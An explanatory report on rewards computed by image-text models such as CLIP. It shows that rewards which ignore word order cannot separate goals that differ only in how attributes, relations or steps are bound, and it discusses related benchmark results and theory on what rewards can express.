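# Rewards that ignore word order: which goals they can express, and what goal an agent learns from them

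## Rewarding an agent for matching a sentence

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which behaviour earns a high score, called the reward. The designer uses the reward to define the task, and writing a good one is often hard. Since 2022, several groups of researchers have tried describing the goal in one English sentence instead. An existing image-text model, usually OpenAI's CLIP, rates how well a picture of the scene matches the sentence, and that rating is the reward.

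CLIP's ratings depend heavily on which words a sentence contains and much less reliably on how those words are combined. "A red cube and a blue ball" and "a blue cube and a red ball" can get almost the same rating for the same picture, although no single cube and ball can fit both descriptions. An agent that learns from these ratings may therefore earn a high reward for producing the wrong scene.

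### A table, a cube and a ball

In a small invented world, a cube and a ball stand side by side on a table, and each is either red or blue. At each step, a program can repaint one object, swap the two, or do nothing. The program is the agent, and the table with everything on it is the environment. The vocabulary follows OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online introduction to reinforcement learning.

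The state is a complete description of the environment at one moment. Here it consists of the colour of the cube, the colour of the ball, and which of the two is on the left. Each has two possible values, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible states. An agent that works from a camera receives only an observation, an image that may leave out part of the state.

The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action. In current systems it is usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's numerical weights. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number that rates the state it has reached. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, that is, over one run from start to finish. (Many algorithms count later rewards for a little less than earlier ones, which favours quick solutions.)

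Suppose an episode lasts ten actions and the designer wants a red cube and a blue ball. She gives a reward of 1 after every action that leaves the cube red and the ball blue, and 0 otherwise. The episode starts with a blue cube and a red ball. A policy that paints the cube red, then paints the ball blue, and then leaves the table alone gets 0 for its first action and 1 for each of the other nine, so its return is 9. A policy that idles for three actions before doing the same has a return of 6. Training is a search for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over any randomness in the starting state, the environment and the policy.

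Painting the ball first and the cube second also earns 9. Such ties are normal. OpenAI notes that when several actions lead to the same highest return, all of them are optimal. This tie is harmless because both orders end at the same table, but ties become a problem when the policies end at different tables.

### How CLIP learns to score a match

The designer could give those rewards because code in a simulator can look up the colours. A robot in a real kitchen has only its camera, so somebody has to turn the picture into a reward. *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language* (Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell, 2022) lists the usual alternatives, demonstrations and pictures of the finished goal, and objects that both take a lot of work to collect. A goal picture also specifies details that a sentence can leave open. If the task is to go to a chair next to a tall flowering plant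 and the picture happens to show a red chair and a yellow flower, the agent may not go to a blue chair next to a red flower.

To use a sentence, one needs a measure of how well it fits an image, and CLIP supplies one. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each with the text that accompanied it. CLIP consists of two neural networks, or encoders. The image encoder turns an image into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. The measure of fit is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

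cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (‖v‖ ‖w‖)

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. Vectors that point the same way score 1, vectors at right angles score 0, and opposite vectors score −1. For example, with two entries instead of several hundred, v = (3, 4) and w = (4, 3) score (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96.

Before training, the angles mean nothing. In each training step, the two encoders process a batch of N images and their N captions, and every image is compared with every caption, giving N × N cosines. Training adjusts both encoders so that the N cosines between an image and its own caption rise and the others fall. OpenAI's *CLIP*, a plain-language account of the model, describes the task as picking which of 32,768 randomly sampled text snippets belongs to a given image. Because the encoders learn from the contrast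 between matching and mismatched pairs, CLIP is called a contrastive image-text model. Once trained, it can compare images with sentences that weren't written for them. For instance, to sort photographs of dogs from photographs of cats, one checks whether "a photo of a dog" or "a photo of a cat" scores higher for each photograph.

### From score to reward

The step from here to reinforcement learning is short. Let s be a state and g a goal sentence. Draw s as an image, let f_I be CLIP's image encoder and f_T its text encoder, and define the reward as

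R(s, g) = cos( f_I(image of s), f_T(g) ).

*Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) uses this reward in its basic form, with plain sentences such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The formula rates one image at a time, so it suits sentences that describe a finished state better than those that describe an action.

In the table world, the goal sentence is "a red cube and a blue ball", which the text encoder converts into a vector once, at the start of training. At one training step, both objects are blue. The agent paints the cube red, and the simulator renders the new table as an image. The image encoder converts this image into a vector, and the reward is the cosine between the two vectors. The new table scores 0.29, while the table with two blue objects scored 0.24 (both numbers are invented). The learning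 algorithm then changes the policy's weights so that actions with a higher return become more likely. CLIP's weights stay fixed. In practice, Rocamonde and colleagues stored the images as the agent acted, scored them in batches at regular intervals, and ran an ordinary learning algorithm on the results.

In the basic set-up, the policy does not receive the sentence as an input. The sentence affects training only through one score per image, so a distinction that doesn't change the scores makes no difference to the agent. Learning depends on the differences between the scores of different scenes, and hardly at all on their absolute size. For example, adding 0.1 to every score would raise the return of every ten-action episode by exactly 1 and leave the ranking of policies unchanged.

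Rocamonde and colleagues credit Mahmoudieh and colleagues with the first successful use of CLIP as a reward for robotic manipulation tasks stated in language. Mahmoudieh and colleagues first used the product of CLIP's image and text vectors as the reward. They found that it missed spatial relations between objects, so they retrained CLIP on automatically generated captions about position. Rocamonde and colleagues taught a simulated humanoid several poses without retraining CLIP.

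Researchers still reward agents for matching a sentence. *MARVL* (2026) describes image-text models as a source of reward as "a rapidly growing direction in reinforcement learning", and *VLM-AR3L* (2026) includes the plain cosine reward among its baselines. In *Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026), the score is 0.7 times the similarity between the image and the goal sentence, minus 0.3 times the similarity between the image and the first image of the episode. The subtracted term discourages the agent from leaving things as they were. Zhang and colleagues add a reward built on this score to the task's hand-written reward. One of their test sentences is "The red cube is stacked on the green cube", and the same words can be reordered to describe the opposite stack, "The green cube is stacked on the red cube".

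Other variants change other parts of the reward calculation. *RMTL* (2026), which builds on a refinement by Rocamonde and colleagues, gives extra weight to change along the direction from a neutral sentence, "a robot gripper and a red cube on a table", to a sentence for the next small step of the task. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) averages the cosine over a group of sentences and adds the result to the environment's reward. In all of these designs, the goal sentence enters only as a vector from the text encoder, which the method compares with an image's vector. If that comparison loses the difference between two sentences, a first-frame penalty or an average over several prompts does not by itself restore it.

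### Same words, different tables

Binding is the matter of which attribute belongs to which object. "A red cube and a blue ball" binds red to the cube and blue to the ball, and "a blue cube and a red ball" binds them the other way round. A relation holds between objects: the cube is left of the ball, or the ball is left of the cube. English expresses both largely through word order, and for that reason one set of words can describe several different tables. The eight words of "a red cube left of a blue ball" yield four such goals, and each of them fits exactly one of the eight states:

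| Goal sentence | Cube | Ball | On the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| a red cube left of a blue ball | red | blue | cube |
| a blue cube left of a red ball | blue | red | cube |
| a blue ball left of a red cube | red | blue | ball |
| a red ball left of a blue cube | blue | red | ball |

Each of the lower three sentences is a swapped goal of the first, meaning a different goal made by rearranging the same words. Some rearrangements don't change the goal. "A blue ball and a red cube" describes the same table as "a red cube and a blue ball", so a reward that ignores this difference in order does no harm.

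A bag of words is the words of a text without their order. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) applies the term to image-text models that treat their inputs as unordered sets of concepts. It contrasts this with binding ability, the capacity to link attributes to the right objects. Its standard test pairs an image captioned "red cube and blue sphere" with the altered caption "blue cube and red sphere", and CLIP often fails to prefer the correct caption.

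A bag-of-words reward depends on which words the goal sentence contains, but not on their order or grouping. This is an idealization, since real scores for two sentences with the same words in a different order differ at least a little. Under a bag-of-words reward, all four sentences in the table give the same number for any given scene. A designer who typed the second sentence instead of the first would therefore get the same rewards throughout training and, apart from random variation between training runs, the same agent. Suppose both objects start out blue, with the cube on the left. Painting the cube red completes the first goal and painting the ball red completes the second, but the choice of sentence doesn't affect which action gets the higher reward.

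Rocamonde and colleagues name two ways a reward from an image-text model can go wrong: the description may not contain enough information about what the human intends, or the model may generalize poorly. The sentences in the table contain everything the designer needs, so any loss of information happens when the model uses the sentence to compute the score.

### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent that did well in training acts competently in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Published definitions differ in detail. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on the video game CoinRun, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still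 made its way past the obstacles to the end and generally ignored the coin.

The reward in CoinRun was 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else, as the designers intended. Running to the end was a proxy goal, an unintended goal that earned about as much in training as the intended one. Proxy goals are also possible in the table world. If the cube is on the left in every training episode, "paint the cube red" and "paint the left-hand object red" call for the same actions until the cube is placed on the right.

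In CoinRun, the ambiguity came from the training levels. A single level with the coin halfway along would have rewarded an agent that went for the coin and given nothing to one that jumped over it. A bag-of-words reward gives a goal sentence and its swapped version the same score in every scene, so new training tables cannot make the reward distinguish the two sentences. What the agent does then depends on how the scenes compare in score, which scenes it meets in training, and what its learning algorithm picks up most easily. The remaining questions are which goals such a reward can distinguish and what the agent learns to pursue where it cannot.

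## What it means for a reward to ignore word order and binding

A reward for matching a sentence has two inputs, a scene and a sentence, and the binding can get lost in either. Let scene A be a table with a red cube and a blue ball, and scene B a table with a blue cube and a red ball. Sentence a, "a red cube and a blue ball", describes scene A, and sentence b, "a blue cube and a red ball", describes scene B. For now it doesn't matter which object is on the left.

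A reward R has text-side invariance if every scene gets the same score for a goal sentence and for its swapped version:

R(s, g) = R(s, g′) for every state s,

where g′ rearranges the words of g. It has scene-side invariance if, for a fixed sentence, two scenes with the same parts combined differently get the same score:

R(s, g) = R(s′, g) for every sentence g,

where s′ recombines the parts of s. Scenes A and B are such a pair, because each contains a cube, a ball, something red and something blue. A bag-of-words reward has text-side invariance by definition and may or may not have scene-side invariance. Neither name is standard in the literature, and the derivations and numbers below are original wherever no source is named.

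### The same scene every time, or a tie

The two properties have different effects on an agent, as some invented scores show:

| Reward | Sentence a: scene A, scene B | Sentence b: scene A, scene B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither invariance | 0.31, 0.29 | 0.29, 0.31 |
| Text-side only | 0.31, 0.30 | 0.31, 0.30 |
| Scene-side only | 0.31, 0.31 | 0.29, 0.29 |
| Both | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.30 |

With text-side invariance alone, R(A, a) = R(A, b) and R(B, a) = R(B, b). If scene A scores higher than scene B for one sentence, it scores higher by the same margin for the other. The reward can therefore be correct for at most one of the two swapped goals.

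Testing with a single sentence is misleading here. If a designer types sentence a and gets a red cube and a blue ball, she learns that the reward favours scene A, but not whether her word order affected the result. To find out, she has to score both scenes with both sentences.

With scene-side invariance, scenes A and B get the same score for each sentence. Changing the sentence can still shift both scores together, as it does in the table, but this doesn't affect training. If both invariances hold, all four scores are equal. Either way, the reward doesn't favor either of the two tables, so something else must determine which one the agent produces.

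### Adding up the words

The simplest text encoder that ignores word order gives each word w its own vector φ(w) and adds the vectors up:

f_T(g) = φ(w₁) + φ(w₂) + … + φ(wₙ).

A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so sentences a and b get the same vector. The image's vector doesn't depend on the sentence. The cosine between the image's vector and the sentence's vector is therefore the same for a and b in every scene, which is text-side invariance.

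For example, let φ(red) = (2, 0), φ(blue) = (0, 1), φ(cube) = (1, 1) and φ(ball) = (0, 2), and ignore the small words. Both sentences then have the vector (3, 4). If the image encoder maps scene A to (4, 3) and scene B to (3, 4), scene A scores 0.96 and scene B scores 1 for either sentence. The reward is higher for scene B even when the designer asked for scene A.

Addition can have a similar effect on the image side. An image encoder that adds one vector for each colour and one for each shape in the picture produces the same total for scenes A and B, so the reward has scene-side invariance. But if the encoder adds one vector for each whole object, such as the red cube or the blue ball, the totals for the two scenes can differ.

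A plain sum is only one way to ignore order. Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, worked out the general form. Their theorem covers functions of a set whose elements come from a countable collection, such as the words in a dictionary. Such a function ignores the order of the elements if and only if one can write it as

ρ( φ(x₁) + φ(x₂) + … + φ(xₙ) )

for suitable φ and ρ. The recipe is to add first and then apply a further function ρ, which can be as complicated as one likes.

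The argument above proves one half of the theorem, because if the total doesn't depend on the order, nothing computed from it does either. The other half requires a total from which the elements can be recovered. For a small vocabulary, a decimal code is enough. If "red" counts as 1, "cube" as 10, "blue" as 100 and "ball" as 1,000, both sentences add up to 1,111. The digits identify which words occurred, so ρ can be chosen to return any value for that combination of words. A set contains each element only once, whereas sentences can repeat words, but *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets* (2019) also applies the form to lists, with the sum running over every entry. In the decimal code, a second "red" would raise the total to 1,112.

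The extra function matters when a scene contains only some of the parts. With a plain sum, the score splits into one contribution per word, since v · (φ(red) + φ(cube) + …) = v · φ(red) + v · φ(cube) + …, and dividing by the lengths of the two vectors only rescales the contributions. A strong match on one word can then make up for a missing one. Suppose the contributions are as follows:

| Scene | red | cube | blue | ball | Sum | Smallest |
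|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube, blue ball | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Red cube, red ball | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.00 |

The plain sum gives partial credit, and in this case it scores a table with nothing blue on it higher. A reward equal to the smallest of the four contributions would require every part to be present. It also ignores word order, because the smallest of four numbers doesn't depend on their order. It fits the general form too, since Zaheer and colleagues allow φ to depend on additional information, which here would be the scene.

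An order-blind reward can thus be as strict as the designer wants about which parts a scene must contain. For instance, it could give no reward for a table with a second red object. But no choice of φ and ρ can give sentences a and b different rewards, because ρ receives the same total for both.

### How many goals share one bag

Under text-side invariance, all goals with the same words share one reward function, and the number of such goals grows quickly with the number of objects. Suppose a scene has k different shapes and k different colours, one for each shape. The colours can be bound to the shapes in k! = k × (k − 1) × … × 1 ways. If the sentence also gives the order of the shapes from left to right, each binding has k! possible orders, so there are (k!)² goals. With two objects, these are the four goals that share the words of "a red cube left of a blue ball".

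The same is true of instructions with several steps. A list of n steps has n! possible orders, so "wipe the table, then water the plant, then feed the cat" has the same words as five other schedules.

We can measure the lost information in bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If N goals share a bag of words and the designer is equally likely to want any of them, the bag leaves out log₂ N bits about which one the designer wants.

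| Objects | Bindings | Bits lost | Bindings and positions | Bits lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 6 | 2.6 | 36 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 24 | 4.6 | 576 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 120 | 6.9 | 14,400 | 13.8 |

The table world has eight states, so singling out one takes 3 bits. The full sentence "a red cube left of a blue ball" supplies all three. Its bag of words narrows the eight states to four, so it keeps only one bit, which is that the cube and the ball differ in colour. The two lost bits are which object is red and which is on the left.

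These losses are the largest possible for each number of goals. If people who use the words of sentence a want the red cube nine times out of ten, the binding carries only about 0.47 bits on average, and a sentence whose words make sense in only one arrangement loses almost nothing. Everyday goals vary a good deal in how much information the binding carries. If all N goals are equally likely and one of the N scenes scores highest, that scene scores highest for all N sentences and is the right one in only one case out of N. With three coloured objects in a row, that is one case in 36.

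### A contrast between four scores

Whether a reward takes account of the binding shows up in the four scores for two scenes and two sentences. The interaction contrast Δ is the sum of the matched scores minus the sum of the mismatched ones:

Δ = R(A, a) + R(B, b) − R(A, b) − R(B, a).

To reward both goals correctly, scene A must beat scene B for sentence a, and scene B must beat scene A for sentence b. Grouping the terms by sentence gives

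Δ = [R(A, a) − R(B, a)] + [R(B, b) − R(A, b)].

If both goals earn the correct reward, both brackets are positive, and so is Δ. Grouping the same terms by scene gives

Δ = [R(A, a) − R(A, b)] + [R(B, b) − R(B, a)].

Text-side invariance makes both of these brackets zero, so Δ = 0. Scene-side invariance also gives Δ = 0, because it makes both brackets zero when the terms are grouped by sentence.

A positive Δ is necessary, but it isn't enough. Take these invented scores:

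| | Scene A | Scene B |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence a | 0.310 | 0.314 |
| Sentence b | 0.306 | 0.313 |

Here Δ = 0.310 + 0.313 − 0.306 − 0.314 = 0.003. This is positive, so the reward responds to the word swap in the right direction. But scene B still scores higher than scene A for sentence a, so an agent trained on sentence a earns more reward for scene B, the wrong one.

The cause is a bias towards scene B that is unrelated to word order. Perhaps the red ball is a little larger or better lit than the red cube. Scene B leads by 0.004 under sentence a and by 0.007 under sentence b. The sum of these two leads, L, is 0.011. Scene A's lead under sentence a is (Δ − L)/2, and scene B's lead under sentence b is (Δ + L)/2. Both are positive exactly when Δ is larger than the absolute value of L. In the example, Δ would have to be more than 0.011, nearly four times its actual value.

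A term that depends only on the scene cancels out of Δ but changes L. The first-frame penalty in Reward-Zero is one such term, and it can tip the balance from one table to the other. (This cancellation also makes Δ useful for repairing a reward.)

The exact result needs a tolerance before it applies to real text encoders. Suppose that swapping the words never changes any scene's score by more than a small amount ε. Each bracket in the grouping by scene then lies between −ε and ε, so Δ is at most 2ε. Since Δ is also the difference between scene B's leads under the two sentences, a scene that leads by more than 2ε under one sentence must also lead under the other. If ε is 0.004, for example, a scene with a lead of 0.01 under one sentence wins under both. The same scene can therefore win under both sentences even when text-side invariance is only approximate, as long as the effect of word order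 is small compared with the other differences between the pictures.

### Δ on a benchmark of swapped captions

Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tested image-text models on this kind of two-by-two comparison in *Winoground*. Expert annotators put together 400 examples, each with two images and two captions that contain the same words in a different order. One measure, the image score, counts an example as solved if the model picks the right image for each caption, which is the condition for rewarding both swapped goals correctly. Thrush and colleagues point out that bag-of-words models could in theory do well on earlier tests but not on this one. They fail on the image score because it requires Δ > 0, while text-side invariance forces Δ = 0.

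A model that assigned scores at random would reach an image score of 25%, because it would get each of two independent comparisons right half the time. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports 11% for CLIP, 13.25% for the newer model SigLIP 2 and 17% for a larger version of SigLIP 2. A strong lean would explain why these trained models do worse than chance. When L outweighs Δ, the model gives the same image the higher score for both captions, so it gets one comparison right and the other wrong, and the example counts as a failure. A model with perfect text-side invariance would have an image score of zero, even though it would get half of the individual comparisons right if no images tied.

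Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025) argue in *Test-Time Matching* that the group score, the strictest measure in use, understates what models can do. It requires each correct image-caption pair to score higher than both wrong pairs. They propose testing instead whether the correct matching of images to captions has the highest total score. For two images and two captions, this condition is Δ > 0. On Winoground, SigLIP-B16 passes the group score in 10.25% of the examples and the matching test in 67%. Part of the difference arises because the matching test is easier to pass by chance, with random scores passing it one time in two and the group score one time in six. Still, in more than half of the examples, Δ was positive while at least one of the separate comparisons was wrong, as in the invented table.

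The matching test is too lenient for judging a reward. It provides two images and two captions, along with the fact that they pair one to one. An agent trains on only one caption. If the wrong scene scores higher for that caption, the agent gets more reward for the wrong scene, regardless of the other caption's scores.

### Tasks that no reward of the usual kind can express

Other work studies what rewards can express in principle, mostly without involving sentences. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider a designer who must choose a reward function that gets a learning agent to carry out a task. The reward must be Markov, meaning it can depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on anything earlier. The designer can describe the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of sequences of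 states and actions. For each type of description, they prove that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

One of their examples is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Four policies are acceptable (always left, always right, always up and always down), and no Markov reward ranks these four above all others. A smaller example has two states and two actions, and the task is to choose each action in exactly one of the states. To see the difficulty in a simple case, suppose the agent passes through both states whatever it does. Its return is then what it earns in the first state plus what it earns in the second. Write V₁₂ for the return from action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, and so on. Then

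V₁₂ + V₂₁ = V₁₁ + V₂₂.

If the two acceptable policies both have the highest possible return, the two unacceptable ones must too. The arithmetic is the same as for Δ = 0, because the contributions are added separately and no combination can be worth more than their sum.

Tasks that no reward can express also occur outside a few contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew sets of acceptable policies at random in small environments and checked each set with an algorithm that finds a suitable reward whenever one exists. In nearly all the settings they tried, some sets had no suitable reward.

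Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, set a stricter standard for expressing a task. In their main results, the reward must rank all policies correctly, including mediocre ones, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy. They show that a reward based only on the current state and action can't do this for most tasks in three families. It can't express tasks with several objectives unless the objectives are combined in a fixed weighted sum. It also can't express the standard forms of risk aversion, such as preferring a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11. The third family is tasks about what the agent could do, for example that it should always be able to return to its starting point. In any one environment, some ordinary reward reproduces the ranking for such a task, but for most of these tasks no single reward does so in every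 environment.

None of these results rules out a reward for "a red cube and a blue ball". The designer's hand-written reward for that goal depends only on the state, and similar rewards exist for the swapped goals. Skalse and Abate also note that for any single deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, some Markov reward makes it optimal. Each of the four goals in the table world therefore has a suitable reward function, but a text encoder that ignores word order assigns the same function to all four sentences, so at least three of the goals get the wrong one.

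The limit, then, lies in how the goal is read. Abel and colleagues come close to this point when they briefly remark that a reward may fail to convey a task Alice states in natural language, because language and reward describe things at such different levels of abstraction. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) presents their theorem as a limitation of one notation for goals, the Markov reward. A richer notation can overcome that limitation, but it doesn't help if the goal's word order has already been lost.

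In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), an agent on a grid gets a reward of 1 for going to the coffee machine and then to the office. Its position alone can't determine the reward, because being in the office earns the reward only if the agent has already been to the coffee machine. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) handles such tasks by defining the reward as a function of the whole history of states and actions. In a similar office world, it gives rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for successive sub-tasks if the agent reaches them in the right order. However, *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compared 17 ways of stating an objective, including arbitrary functions of the whole history, and found none that was both the most expressive and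 easy to optimize with current techniques.

Suppose a designer uses a reward R(h, g), where h is the complete history and g is the goal sentence. Let g be the original errand and g′ be "go to the office, then to the coffee machine", which has the same words in a different order. If the text encoder ignores word order, then R(h, g) = R(h, g′) for every history h, by the same argument as for single states. The reward can now give different values to a history in which the agent fetched coffee first and one in which it went to the office first. But the difference between those values is the same for both sentences, so Δ for the two histories and the two sentences is zero.

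Rewards learned from human preferences have a similar pair of limits. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) studies rewards that a model computes from an embedding, a vector that summarizes a response. If the embedding is too coarse, responses that people can tell apart get the same vector and therefore the same reward. A more detailed embedding can separate them, but people's preferences may still form a cycle, with the first response preferred to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. No reward that gives each response a single number can reproduce such a cycle.

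In the errand example, too, each fix solves only its own problem. Even if the text encoder preserved word order perfectly, a reward based only on the agent's current position could not depend on whether the agent got coffee before going to the office.

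## Which goals can and cannot be told apart

A bag-of-words reward can be right for a goal if the goal's words make sense in only one order, or if all their sensible orders describe the same scenes, because the words alone then identify the goal. CLIP's scores may still be wrong for other reasons. If two sensible orders describe different scenes, they share a reward, which can be right for at most one of them. The conclusions below assume that text-side invariance holds exactly, and the examples are invented unless a source is named.

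### Goals that the words settle

The simplest goal is the presence of an object, such as "a banana". No reordering of the words gives a different goal, so a reward that ignores word order can still score a scene with a banana higher than a scene without one.

A pose or state of a single body is almost as simple. "A humanoid robot kneeling" and "a kneeling humanoid robot" describe the same pose, and a reward can rate it above standing without using word order. Rocamonde and colleagues tried eight such goals with the CLIP reward. A human rater watched 100 runs per task and counted a run as a success if the humanoid performed the task for at least half the time. The success rate was 100% for kneeling, the lotus position, standing up, raised arms and the splits, 64% for hands on hips, and 0% for standing on one leg and for crossed arms. Word order can't explain the two complete failures, because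 no sensible rearrangement of "standing on one leg" describes a different pose. Rocamonde and colleagues relate the failures to other known weaknesses of image-text models, such as limited spatial reasoning.

A goal that specifies an attribute of the only object in the scene is equally safe. "A red cube" and "a cube that is red" describe the same table, and a table with a blue cube can score lower. If a ball is next to the cube, "a red cube" still has one sensible reading, so text-side invariance does no harm. But the score now has to depend on whether the red in the picture belongs to the cube. Under scene-side invariance, a blue cube beside a red ball would score as well as a red cube beside a blue ball.

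In some tests of instruction-following, the words of each command determine the goal whatever their order. *ReaSCAN* (Wu, Ong et al., 2021) examined an earlier benchmark called gSCAN, in which an agent on a grid follows commands such as "walk to the red square cautiously". Every command has a verb, one noun with an optional colour and size, and an optional adverb, so anyone can work out the meaning from the scrambled words. Often the agent doesn't need all of them. In a test of the unfamiliar combination "yellow square", the agent needed both colour and shape to find the target in 62.7% of the examples. Colour alone was enough in 25.2% and shape alone in 10.6%. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model combines words correctly.

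A goal that asks for several things together, such as "a cube, a ball and a mug", also means the same thing in any order. The difficulty is that a plain sum gives partial credit for each item. If the cube and the ball are already in view, fetching the mug might add 0.10 to the reward, while holding the ball up to the camera might add 0.12, so the agent earns more by leaving the mug where it is.

A reward equal to the smallest contribution removes this incentive, but it makes learning harder. The reward stays at 0 until the last object arrives, so the agent gets no sign that fetching the cube was progress.

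### Goals that depend on the arrangement

Attribute binding, as with the red cube and the blue ball, is the standard case of a goal that an order-blind reward can't distinguish from its swapped version. Household tasks can have the same structure. *The Human-VLA Communication Gap* (Xu and Wu, 2026), a study of how people phrase requests to robots, uses a task in which yellow objects belong in the left bin and blue objects in the right bin. Swapping the two colours in the instruction leaves the same set of words, but every object ends up in the other bin.

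Xu and Wu also give a shorter request for this task, "I want the objects sorted by color," which does not specify which colour goes into which bin. Under a bag-of-words reward, the longer request does not specify this either, so the designer gains nothing on this point by using it.

Relations such as "on", "inside" and "left of" are asymmetric. If a cube is on a ball, the ball isn't on the cube. In *Same Goal, Different Words*, Abbas, Seraj and colleagues (2026) tested robot-control models in a simulator, including in a scene with two bowls. "Stack the left bowl on the right bowl" and "Stack the right bowl on the left bowl" use the same words but call for opposite stacks. Both are realistic tasks, but an order-blind reward can be right for only one of them.

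Pairs of opposites such as "left" and "right" can hide the problem. Take a mustard bottle and a box:

| Sentence | Side of the box where the mustard belongs |
|---|---|
| the mustard is right of the box | right |
| the box is right of the mustard | left |
| the mustard is left of the box | left |
| the box is left of the mustard | right |

The two sentences with "right" contain the same words, and so do the two with "left". An order-blind reward could therefore favour the mustard on the right whenever the sentence contains "right", and on the left whenever it contains "left". It would be correct for both sentences that start with the mustard and wrong for both that start with the box. A designer who always mentions the mustard first would see the agent respond correctly to "left" and "right", and might conclude that the reward accounts for the whole relation.

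Abbas and colleagues compared equivalent descriptions of this kind. Every instruction was to move the mustard. The robots reached a stable placement in 20 of 24 runs when the instruction described the mustard as right of the box, but in 2 of 24 when it described the box as left of the mustard. The researchers also separately tested the language model that processes text for one of the controllers. It interpreted all ten instructions correctly when the description started with the object to be moved, but four out of ten when it started with the other object. All six errors reversed the relation. A system that relied on the word "left" and ignored the grammar would make the same mistake, though the tests don't establish the cause. These models also receive the instruction as an input, so the results aren't direct evidence about similarity rewards.

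Ignoring the order of two objects loses nothing when the relation between them is symmetric. If a cube is next to a ball, the ball is next to the cube, so "a cube next to a ball" and "a ball next to a cube" describe the same scenes and should get the same reward. The same goes for "near", "touching" and "in the same row as". But word order still determines which object each adjective describes. In one of the commands that Wu and colleagues wrote for their benchmark, the target is in the same column as a blue cylinder and in the same row as a small red circle. If "blue" and "red" are swapped, the agent has to go to a different object. Wu and colleagues put objects on the grid that fit such rearranged commands, so that a bag-of-words model can do no better than chance.

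Swapping the objects in an instruction can also change what the robot should do without changing the result. "Move the can near the sponge" and "move the sponge near the can" lead to the same final picture, but the robot moves a different object in each case. A designer who cares only about the result loses nothing if the reward ignores this difference. If she cares which object moves, a reward based on the final picture is inadequate even with perfect information about word order. Abbas and colleagues saw a similar problem in one run, when the robot moved a bowl instead of a cube and the cube ended up behind the bowl. Their placement check didn't record which object had moved.

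Sentences about who does what to whom depend on word order, as asymmetric relations do. The red robot does the pushing in "the red robot pushes the blue robot" and gets pushed in "the blue robot pushes the red robot". Both scenes are possible, so the reward can't tell them apart either.

Word order also shows which number goes with which noun. "Two cubes and three balls" and "three cubes and two balls" describe different collections of five objects. An order-blind reward can require two of one kind and three of the other, but it cannot use the sentence to determine which kind has three. The same applies to how many times an action is repeated, and Wu and colleagues give "walk twice and jump thrice" as a command that loses necessary information when its words are scrambled.

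The order of steps sometimes shows in the final scene. If a robot goes forward two metres, turns left and goes forward one metre, it ends up two metres ahead of its starting point and one metre to the left. If the two distances are swapped, it ends up one metre ahead and two to the left. A reward based on the robot's position could distinguish these endpoints, but an order-blind text encoder couldn't specify which one the designer wants. When the final scene doesn't show the order of the steps, the reward would also need the history.

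Instructions with several steps are common in the data used to train robots. *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues, 2026) shows 22,164 of them in Language Table, a collection of instructions for pushing blocks around a table. Not all instructions with several steps are reversible, because the words sometimes allow only one order. In "pick the carrot and place it inside the stainless steel pot", an example from another dataset, the robot has to pick up the carrot before it can place it.

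What a "not" applies to can matter just as much. "The cube is on the table and the ball is not" and "the ball is on the table and the cube is not" have the same words but exclude different objects from the table. But "an apple that is not rotten" has only one sensible reading, so an order-blind reward could in principle score it correctly. The problem rarely arises in current robot datasets. Wanna and colleagues found negation in fewer than 1% of the commands in each dataset they studied.

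### When the swapped goal is absurd

Some goals have a swapped version that nobody would ask for. *How to measure the optimality of word or gesture order* (2026), which analyses how people act out events in gestures, calls an event reversible if the one acting and the one acted upon could plausibly swap roles. Its examples are "The boy kicked the girl", which is reversible, and "The boy kicked the ball", which isn't. This report calls a goal reversible if its swapped version is possible in the agent's environment, because a reward's effect depends on whether the agent could bring about the swapped scene.

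"The robot opens the door" is irreversible in this sense. A reward that ignores word order gives "The door opens the robot" the same score in every scene, but this does no harm because no designer wants that goal and no agent can achieve it.

Other swapped goals are odd but possible. "A cup on a saucer" becomes "a saucer on a cup", which a robot arm could easily arrange. Photographs with these words in their captions mostly show the cup on top, so an order-blind model trained on them would probably score that arrangement higher, whichever of the two goals it is given. A designer can therefore rely on the swapped scene being implausible only if she wants the ordinary one.

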